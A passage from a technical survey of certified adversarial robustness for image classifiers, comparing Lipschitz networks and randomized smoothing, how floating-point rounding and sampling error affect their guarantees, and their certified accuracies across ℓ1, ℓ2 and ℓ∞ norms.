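| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.951 | 1.345 |
| 1 | 0.962 | 1.134 |
| 2 | 0.971 | 1.046 |
| 3 | 0.979 | 1.011 |
| 4 | 0.985 | 1.001 |

Across 20 such layers, four steps of power iteration would make the certified radius about 35% too large, while four steps of Gram iteration would make it about 2% too small. In a test by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration converged to the limits of the computer's precision in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. But each Gram step takes more computation because it multiplies two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector.

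Of the ℓ2 layers in earlier sections, CPL and LiResNet run this risk, while AOL and SLL do not. SOC and BCOP run a similar risk because they truncate their calculations. LOT does not, because its guarantee still holds when its iteration stops early. In principle, one can check any finished layer whose matrix W is available. If the largest singular value of WᵀW − I is at most e, the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most √(1 + e). Gram iteration can compute such an e.

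### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote their replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks that code meets its specification. The program bounds the Lipschitz constants by Gram iteration and then compares these bounds with the margins. It calculates with exact fractions instead of rounded decimals. To keep the fractions manageable, it cuts matrix entries to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error.

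On MNIST, the program gave a certified accuracy of 95.40% at radius 0.3, and computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 35.95% at radius 0.141, and the bounds took 19 hours. Once the bounds are ready, each prediction takes about 8 milliseconds. The program accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, which partly explains the low CIFAR-10 result. Its proof also assumes that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic.

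### Rounding inside the network

Toby Murray tested that assumption in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (first version March 2026). Murray found that the verified certifier issued false certificates on all three networks, even though Lipschitz certificates usually understate robustness, which leaves slack that could absorb rounding errors. The false certificates' radii were at most about 0.000002 with 32-bit numbers, too small to matter in practice, but reached 0.009 with 16-bit numbers, equivalent to changing one pixel value by more than two brightness levels.

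At the usual test radii, Murray's search found no false certificates for test images on the normally trained networks. He then altered the networks to contain large internal values that cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors. Each network lost less than two percentage points of clean accuracy. The search now refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates on MNIST and 370, or 7.9%, on CIFAR-10.

Rounding can also affect the computed radius. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found adversarial examples just inside computed radii, even for linear classifiers, whose exact radius has a simple formula. Subtracting a small safety margin does not reliably fix this, because the error depends on the model and the data. Some of their attacks still worked after they reduced the radius by 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which rounds lower bounds down and upper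 bounds up.

### A Lipschitz certificate that allows for rounding

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot cover rounding errors in the network, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant L of the exact network and adds two error terms. The network's computed margin at x, for each rival class, must satisfy

margin > L · ε + E_x + E_ball,

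where E_x bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E_ball bounds it at every input within ε of x.

The proof has three steps. The exact margin at x is at least the computed margin minus E_x. Moving to another input within ε reduces the exact margin by at most L · ε. At that input, the computed margin is at most E_ball below the exact one. So if the computed margin at x is greater than E_x + L · ε + E_ball, the predicted class still has the highest computed score at the other input.

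The certifier computes the error terms layer by layer. Each layer can multiply earlier errors by roughly its largest singular value, and it adds new rounding errors. These new errors grow with the magnitude of the layer's inputs and with n · u, where n is the number of inputs and u is the largest relative error of one rounding. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs, n · u is about 0.0002 with 32-bit numbers and 1.5 with 16-bit numbers.

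The theorem requires standard rounding to the nearest number and no overflow, and the certifier checks for overflow over the whole ball. The theorem also requires activations that act on each value separately without rounding, such as ReLU and the absolute value. MaxMin does not round, but it acts on pairs of values, so the theorem as stated excludes most of the orthogonal networks in earlier sections.

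The table shows how much allowing for rounding worsens the results with 32-bit numbers. The last column uses an extra 64-bit run of the network to measure its internal values, which tightens the error bounds. EMNIST-ByClass contains handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes, and HIGGS contains particle-physics measurements.

| Test set and ℓ2 radius | Clean | Certified, exact arithmetic | Certified, with rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
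|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.40% | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 89.10% | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 57.74% | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| EMNIST-ByClass, 0.3 | 83.07% | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| HIGGS, 0.1 | 71.91% | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |

The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half of its certified accuracy, while the EMNIST-ByClass network, which has the same hidden layers, loses less than a percentage point. Murray attributes the difference to the ratio of input size to certified radius, which is 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for EMNIST-ByClass. Bound propagation can lose even more. On the same CIFAR-10 network, the accuracy certified by the verifier ERAN fell from 41.26% to 3.00% in a comparison that left out some of the rounding.

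Guaranteeing soundness doesn't weaken the results when the method uses 64-bit numbers, but with 16-bit numbers it can't certify anything. Running Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic, with a bound on its rounding errors, cuts the 19-hour calculation for CIFAR-10 to about 20 seconds. The certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches. Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that applies it has no such proof.

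These results leave it unclear whether LipNeXt's certificates hold, because LipNeXt runs in the 16-bit format bfloat16. In that format u is 1/256, so a layer with 4,096 channels has n · u = 16, far beyond the range in which the theory is useful. The certificates may still be valid, since many processors add up 16-bit products in 32-bit precision, which reduces the error. Murray leaves that case to future work.

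### Rounding in randomized smoothing

Rounding affects randomized smoothing differently. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, Voráček and Hein (2022) constructed a classifier with a single input for which the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26, although an adversarial example was 0.8 away.

The guarantees were false because adding noise on a computer does not completely hide the original value. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding −1.98 to 2.10 gives 0.12, and adding −1.97 gives 0.13, but no number it can store gives 0.123. A noisy value of 0.123 therefore cannot have come from 2.10, though it could have come from 0. A base classifier can detect such clues, but the smoothing proof assumes that the noise is exactly Gaussian.

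Small clues from many pixels in an image add up. Voráček and Hein built a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Smoothing certified it on all 1,000 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 3, but every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

The repair for quantized images adds a step to the classifier that rounds every noisy pixel value to the nearest multiple of 1/255 before it enters the network. Since only finitely many values are then possible, the software can calculate their probabilities precisely and draw the noisy values directly, without adding Gaussian noise to the image. In the constructed example, the certified radius falls from 1.26 to 0.6, which is safe.

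The repair slows certification only slightly if all images share the same noise samples, from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. If each image gets new samples, certification takes 31.70 seconds. On an existing smoothed network, the old and new certified accuracies differed by at most 0.4 percentage points at every radius tested. Voráček and Hein therefore found no sign that the fault had distorted results for ordinary networks.

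### Can these faults affect splitting noise and distance networks?

Nobody appears to have tested these attacks on splitting noise or ℓ∞-distance networks, so the answer has to come from how the methods work.

DSSN does not need to estimate a Lipschitz constant from the weights, so errors in power iteration cannot affect it. Rounding inside the base classifier does not invalidate the guarantee either, because the theorem covers even a network with large rounding errors or weights that an attacker chose. The base classifier receives only the midpoint of an interval, so it does not see the clues in noisy pixels.

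The base classifier must return the same output for the same input. Floating-point sums depend on the order of addition, and graphics cards can change that order between runs or batch sizes. A nearly tied vote could then change even though the base classifier's input had not.

Rounding can also affect the cuts. At λ = 6.06, they are 1/255 apart and extend to about 12.1, but 16-bit floating-point numbers between 8 and 16 are 1/128 apart. In that format, some cuts would round to the same value, and the probabilities in the proof would no longer be exact. Integer arithmetic avoids this and also makes the vote count exact.

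Distance networks have a Lipschitz constant of 1 whatever their weights, so they need neither power iteration nor Gram iteration. The mistake most similar to truncating a series would be to certify a network before its training has switched from p = 1000 to true ℓ∞ distances, which could make the radii about 5% too large.

Rounding affects distance networks, but the errors should accumulate slowly. Voráček and Hein argue that errors in Lipschitz networks start at around 10⁻⁸ and grow little, because the layers have small Lipschitz constants. A distance neuron also takes a maximum, which adds no rounding error, instead of summing thousands of products. Suppose all values in a six-layer network stay below 16 and each neuron rounds twice, once for the subtraction and once for the bias. With 32-bit numbers, an extra margin of about 0.00005 would cover the errors in two scores at two inputs. Certifying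 a radius of 8/255 already requires a margin of 0.063. With 16-bit numbers, the extra margin would be 0.375, which is too large for a useful certificate.

The estimate depends on the internal values staying small. Someone who controlled the weights could probably make those values much larger, as Murray did with ordinary networks, so a sound certifier for distance networks would have to check how large the values get.

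## Randomized smoothing compared, norm by norm

A randomized smoothing certificate is subject to sampling error as well as rounding error. Storing numbers with more digits reduces rounding error, but reducing sampling error requires running the network more times on each image.

### What a sample can prove

Under Gaussian noise the certified radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁), which grows without limit as p₁ approaches 1. But no finite sample can show that p₁ equals 1. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that with n noisy copies and a failure rate of α, the standard lower bound on p₁ never exceeds α^(1/n). If p₁ were α^(1/n), all n copies would agree with probability α, so even a unanimous vote cannot rule that value out.

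With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the bound is at most 0.99993 and the radius at most 3.81σ. More copies raise this limit only slowly.

| Noisy copies | Largest radius at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies. According to Voráček, this limit explains the sharp drop at the end of many published curves of certified accuracy. A better bound, with the same failure rate α, uses one extra random number w between 0 and 1. After a unanimous vote, this bound equals (α/w)^(1/n), capped at 1, and is never below the standard bound.

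Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1% failure rate unacceptable for security-critical uses, and object that lowering it takes significantly more copies. But the number of copies needed for a given limit grows with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the failure rate, so cutting the rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the copies needed.

Smoothing also abstains when the lower bound on p₁ is not above one half. The usual shortcut, p₂ = 1 − p₁, makes this more common, because strong noise spreads the votes over many classes. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) compares radii with and without the shortcut on ImageNet images. The radii agreed at σ = 0.25. At σ = 0.5 the shortcut cut the radius by more than half, and at σ = 0.6 it certified nothing.

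The system can also abstain under attack, even when the certificate is correct. The certificate describes the ideal vote over all possible noise, but the running system only estimates that vote from a sample of noisy copies. Suppose p₁ = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, which gives a radius of 1.16. An attack at distance 1.1 can reduce the top class's share to 55%. Telling 55% from an even split takes about a thousand copies, so a system that uses fewer to save time may return no answer.

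### Seconds per image

Cohen and colleagues needed about 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image with randomized smoothing on one Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that the 50,000 validation images would take more than 1,500 hours at that rate. LiResNet certifies them in under a minute. Hu and colleagues note that smoothing is so slow that most experiments with it have used 1,000 test images or fewer.

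Randomized smoothing is still slow on newer hardware. On an Nvidia A100, Lin and colleagues measured 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for a ResNet-110 and 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image for a vision transformer. Small devices take far longer because they can process few noisy copies at once. The same ResNet-110 took 92 seconds on a Jetson Orin Nano, and SqueezeNet, a compact network, took 691 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 4.

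### Faster estimates

For most images, checking whether a radius of 0.5 holds takes fewer than 100,000 noisy copies, because the vote is clear before then. But checking the result after every copy and stopping once it looks favourable would invalidate an ordinary confidence bound, because each check is another chance to be wrong.

Voráček solves this with an imaginary betting game. For each candidate value p of the top class's share, a gambler bets on every vote at odds that would be fair if p were correct. A gambler who starts a fair game with 1 unit has a probability of at most 0.001 of ever reaching 1,000 units. If the gambler reaches 1,000, the procedure can reject p, however many times it has checked. On CIFAR-10, deciding whether a radius of 0.5 held took 531 copies and 0.05 seconds on average, compared with 1,976 copies for an earlier adaptive method. At radius 2, the two methods took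 2,130 and 4,623 copies. The failure rate is the same as before, but the user must fix the radius in advance and gets only a yes or no answer.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives an approximate formula for the expected loss in certified radius when using a smaller, fixed sample. The formula also applies to models that process images and text together.

Park and colleagues' RRISE method certifies a new image without sampling. Beforehand, it runs the base classifier on up to 10,000 noisy copies of each training image and records the vote shares. It then trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict those shares from the clean image. A calibration step compares the surrogate's predictions with sampled votes on held-out images and finds an allowance δ that covers most of the surrogate's overestimates. If the surrogate predicts 95% for the top class, δ is 0.10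 and σ is 0.25, the radius is 0.25 · Φ⁻¹(0.95 − 0.10), or about 0.26.

On CIFAR-10, RRISE certified 70.26% of images at radius 0, compared with 70.88% for 10,000 samples per image. Including preparation, RRISE requires less total computation than full sampling after 50,000 to 100,000 images, and less than adaptive sampling after about 200,000.

The guarantee is much weaker, however. The paper's main results allow a 25% failure rate for both RRISE and the sampling methods, although its appendix also tests rates down to 1%. RRISE's rate is an average over images, so the failures could concentrate on difficult ones. The guarantee also assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, which attacked images do not. Under the certificate, the smoothed classifier keeps its answer throughout the ball, but the deployed system returns the surrogate's answer, so an attacker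 may still find a nearby image on which the surrogate is wrong.

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing is also fast, at 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, but its ℓ2 figures depend on the same unproved approximation as its ℓ1 figures.

### Denoising before classification

The best ℓ2 results for smoothing come from classifiers that were not trained on noisy images. Denoised smoothing places a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and treats the pair as the base classifier. The certificate still applies because it holds for any base classifier. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr et al., 2022) uses a diffusion model as the denoiser, so both parts can be existing pretrained networks.

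A diffusion model learns to remove noise at many strengths, each labelled by a time step. For each noisy copy, the procedure picks the step whose noise matches σ, rescales the copy, and uses the model to predict the noise. Subtracting the prediction gives a clean-looking image in a single pass. Running the full step-by-step process would take longer and accumulate errors.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show what remains after that pass. If the true noise is σε and the model predicts σε̂, the classifier receives

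x + σ(ε − ε̂).

Any error in the denoiser's prediction of the noise stays in the image, multiplied by the noise level σ. Across 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the original and denoised versions grew steadily with σ. One remedy is to search for the noise that makes the denoised image hardest to classify, then train the classifier on those images. This improved on the best earlier ℓ2 results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

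Using a single value of σ is a compromise, because small values keep the image readable but limit the radius, and large values do the opposite. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose σ separately for each image. Because an attacker could exploit a σ that changes with the input, the method also smooths the network that chooses it. This smoothing gives a radius within which σ stays the same, and a second smoothed classifier gives a radius within which the class stays the same. The final certificate is the smaller of the two radii, and the two failure rates are added together.

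This takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 15.6% higher at radius 0.5 and 15.7% higher at radius 1 than that of earlier methods that adapt the noise. These are relative gains, so an accuracy of 40% would rise to about 46%.

### Lipschitz networks against smoothing in ℓ2

The two literatures rarely report the same radii. Work on Lipschitz networks uses 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42), while work on smoothing usually uses multiples of 0.25. The table therefore pairs the nearest radii, with the smoothing radius in brackets.

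| Test set and method | 0.14 (0.12) | 0.28 (0.25) | 0.42 (0.5) | 1 (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, no extra data | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% | no result |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian smoothing | 58.4% | 51.8% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-10, smoothed ensemble | 64.7% | 60.1% | 48.4% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, generated images | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | no result |
| CIFAR-10, diffusion denoiser | no result | 79.3% | 65.5% | 35.5% |
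| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 41.2% | no result | no result | 22.4% |
| ImageNet, Gaussian smoothing | 55.4% | 52.7% | 45.4% | 34.6% |
| ImageNet, diffusion denoiser | no result | no result | 71.1% | 54.3% |

The figures for Gaussian smoothing and the ensemble come from Lin and colleagues, who used σ = 0.5 throughout. A smaller σ would probably improve these results at small radii. The denoiser figures come from Carlini and colleagues, who chose the best σ for each radius and fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 classifier.

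On CIFAR-10 without extra data, Lipschitz networks are competitive with randomized smoothing. LipNeXt beats plain Gaussian smoothing at every radius where both have results and roughly matches the ensemble at the two middle radii. At radius 1, the small AOL network with a target radius of 4 reaches 30.8% certified accuracy, slightly more than the ensemble, though with reduced clean accuracy.

Pretraining changes the ranking. The denoiser reaches 65.5% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, while the largest LipNeXt reaches 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42. Certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, so the gap at radius 0.5 is at least 9.7 points.

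On ImageNet, smoothing clearly outperforms deterministic methods even without a denoiser. A vision transformer trained with noise certifies 52.7% of images at radius 0.25, while LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at the smaller radius of 0.14. At radius 1, smoothing with a denoiser certifies more than twice as many images as LipNeXt.

Model size does not explain this, because LipNeXt has two billion parameters and the ImageNet denoiser and classifier together have about 860 million. Data explains part of it, since the classifier that follows the denoiser learned from a larger photograph collection, while LipNeXt trained on ImageNet alone. But being able to use such a classifier is a real advantage of smoothing. A pretrained network has no useful Lipschitz bound, so a Lipschitz method has to train its own layers from scratch.

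Smoothing achieves this with much more computation at inference. Even if computation per pass grew in proportion to the number of parameters, 100,000 passes through an 86-million-parameter transformer would take over 4,000 times as much computation as one pass through the largest LipNeXt. Brau and colleagues describe the single forward pass of a Lipschitz network as the least computation currently known to provide a guarantee.

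### The ℓ∞ norm and the number of pixels

An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so a certificate from Gaussian smoothing must reach that radius to cover it. If the top class has 99% of the vote, the noise's standard deviation σ must be 0.75, three-quarters of the range from black to white. For a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph, the same change has an ℓ2 length of 12.2. If 100,000 noisy copies were sampled and all received the same label, σ would have to be 3.2.

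The converted radius is the largest ℓ∞ radius that p₁ alone can support. The worst-case classifier in the Gaussian proof has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack. An attack within the ℓ∞ ball that changes every pixel value by the same amount can be perpendicular to such a boundary.

Other kinds of noise have a similar limit, as a simple classifier shows. Suppose each pixel value receives independent noise with standard deviation s, and the classifier adds up all d noisy values. An attack that raises every value by ε raises the sum by dε. The noise typically moves the sum by only s√d, because independent errors partly cancel. On CIFAR-10 with s = 0.5 and ε = 8/255, the attack moves the sum by 3.5 standard deviations. If the classifier's threshold is halfway between the average sums before and after the attack, one class gets 96% of the vote before the attack and the other gets 96% after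 it. So with this noise, a certificate based only on the vote cannot cover 8/255 when the top class has 96%.

Three papers from 2020 turned this into general theorems, with different assumptions.

- Kumar, Levine and colleagues, in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, assume independent noise with the same distribution in every coordinate. For a broad class of such noise, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate.
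- Blum, Dick and colleagues, in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, also allow noise that is correlated between pixels, but require the guarantee to hold for every base classifier. In 99% of the pixels, the noise variance must then be at least of the order of dε²(1 − m)/m², where m is the top class's lead.
- Yang and colleagues assume that the certificate uses only how often each label occurs under noise. They proved that such smoothing cannot achieve useful certified accuracy beyond an ℓ∞ radius of the order of 1/√d when d is large.

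These theorems restrict certificates that treat the base classifier as a black box and use only its votes. They do not show that high-dimensional images are impossible to certify in ℓ∞. The theorems do not apply to SortNet, because its certificate relies on the structure of its neurons.

One way round the limit is to learn more about the base classifier. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also measure its votes under a second noise distribution, which rules out some worst-case classifiers that match the first set of votes. They prove that if the base classifier is sufficiently stable under noise, the ℓ2 radius can grow in proportion to √d, which would cancel the loss in the conversion to ℓ∞. The proof does not establish whether real networks are that stable at useful noise levels.

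Another approach is to reduce the input dimension d. Averaging blocks of pixels never increases an ℓ∞ change, so shrinking an ImageNet photograph from 224 to 32 pixels on each side lowers the required ℓ2 radius from 12.2 to 1.74, but it also removes most of the detail. A method by Lyu and colleagues (2024) keeps the full image. Sun and colleagues say that this method splits a fixed noise budget between two stages, does not adapt flexibly to each input, and does not extend to ℓ2.

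How much the limit matters depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of only 0.43. The denoiser certifies 65.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, so it certifies at least 65.5% at 2/255, slightly more than the 64.6% of CC-Dist, which had no pretraining. At 8/255, SortNet certifies 40.4%, and the denoiser can certify at most 35.5%, because that is its result at an ℓ2 radius of 1, which covers an ℓ∞ radius of only 4.6/255.

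On ImageNet, smoothing remains ahead at very small ℓ∞ radii. Carlini and colleagues certified about 38% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, which guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of slightly less than one brightness level. CC-Dist certified 14% at one level, but on images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, which are harder to recognize.

### Why only ℓ1 gets an exact average

For ℓ1, Voráček recommends splitting noise rather than uniform noise. DSSN can average over splitting noise exactly because the union bound depends only on each pixel's own probability of a cut, so all pixels can share one short list of cuts.

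The Gaussian proof, by contrast, needs noise with the right distribution along every direction, including those that combine thousands of pixels, because an ℓ2 attack can point in any direction. Linking the pixels' noise would leave some directions with no noise at all.

Replacing the Gaussian distribution with a fixed list of 100,000 noise vectors would make the classifier deterministic but would not give a deterministic certificate. The theorem describes the average over all Gaussian noise, and the average over the list can behave differently. After a tiny shift of the image, all 100,000 noisy images may differ from every earlier one, so the base classifier could change every vote. Under splitting noise, by contrast, a small shift leaves most of the base classifier's inputs unchanged.

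Exact Gaussian averages do exist for very simple models. Take a two-class linear classifier with w·x + b > 0. Noise changes w·x + b by a normal amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖, so

p₁ = Φ((w·x + b) / (σ‖w‖)).

For a linear classifier, substituting this value of p₁ into R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁) gives (w·x + b)/‖w‖, the exact distance to the boundary, for any σ, but a deep network has no such formula.

### Combining smoothing with Lipschitz layers

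Smoothing can be made faster by repeating only part of the network instead of running all of it thousands of times. In *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, Zeng, Su and Huang (2021) run the first part once, then pass noisy copies of its output through the remaining layers. The first part consists of orthogonal layers, which never increase the ℓ2 distance between two inputs, so a radius certified for its output also holds for the input image. If the repeated layers account for a tenth of the network's computation, certification takes roughly a tenth of the time.

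SPLITZ, which Zhong and Tandon introduced in 2024, divides the network in the same way but aims for a larger radius. It trains the first half to have a small Lipschitz constant L and smooths the second half, so a radius r at the split becomes r/L at the input. This helps only if the first half reduces the attacker's changes more than it reduces the differences between classes. Halving all the features would gain nothing, because the same noise would then be twice as large relative to them. On CIFAR-10, SPLITZ certified 43.2% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1, compared with 39.8% for the best earlier method.

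Delattre and colleagues smooth the whole network but use its Lipschitz constant to improve the estimate. They average class scores between 0 and 1 instead of counting votes. If a score has Lipschitz constant L, its variance under Gaussian noise is at most σ²L². With σ = 0.5 and L = 0.2, this bound is 0.01, whereas a yes-or-no vote can have a variance of 0.25.

A low variance helps only if the confidence bound accounts for it. Hoeffding's inequality, a common choice for such scores, ignores the variance and lowers the estimated score by 0.019 with 10,000 copies and α = 0.001. The empirical Bernstein inequality uses the variance observed in the sample, and lowers the score by only 0.006 when that variance is 0.01. The procedure also works with existing smoothed models without retraining.

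The base network's constant can also tighten the radius itself. Consider a score that rises from 0 to 1 at slope L and is flat elsewhere. Gaussian noise blurs this ramp, and the steepest slope of the blurred version is

L · erf(1 / (2√2 · Lσ)),

where erf is the error function. No other score with the same range and Lipschitz constant can have a steeper average. For L = 1 and σ = 0.5 the result is 0.68. The network's own constant would give 1, and smoothing an arbitrary score would give 0.80. With a margin of 0.6, the radius M/(2L) is 0.44, compared with 0.30 and 0.38.

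All three hybrids still estimate an average from samples, so their guarantees remain probabilistic.

### The norms side by side

Within each norm, the accuracies in this table are for the same test set and radius, but the training data differ, most between LipNeXt and the diffusion denoiser.

| Norm and method | Restriction on the model | Evaluations per certificate | Training | Guarantee | Certified accuracy |
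|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, DSSN | None, but inputs must be quantized | 132 to 3,091 | One network per noise level | Deterministic | CIFAR-10, radius 4: 36.5% (2021) |
| ℓ1, sampled uniform noise | None | 100,000 | One network per noise level | Probabilistic | CIFAR-10, radius 4: 27.1% (2021) |
| ℓ2, LipNeXt | 1-Lipschitz layers only | 1 | From scratch, two billion parameters | Deterministic | ImageNet, radius 1: 22.4% (2026) |
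| ℓ2, diffusion denoiser | None | Typically 10,000 to 100,000 | Pretrained parts, optional fine-tuning | Probabilistic | ImageNet, radius 1: 54.3% (2022) |
| ℓ∞, SortNet | Neurons that sort differences | 1 | From scratch | Deterministic | CIFAR-10, 8/255: 40.4% (2022) |
| ℓ∞, CC-Dist | ReLU network small enough to verify | A search of up to 600 seconds | Teacher and student networks | Deterministic | CIFAR-10, 8/255: 35.5% (2026) |
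| ℓ∞, diffusion denoiser, converted from ℓ2 | None | Typically 10,000 to 100,000 | Pretrained parts, optional fine-tuning | Probabilistic | CIFAR-10, 8/255: at most 35.5% (2022) |
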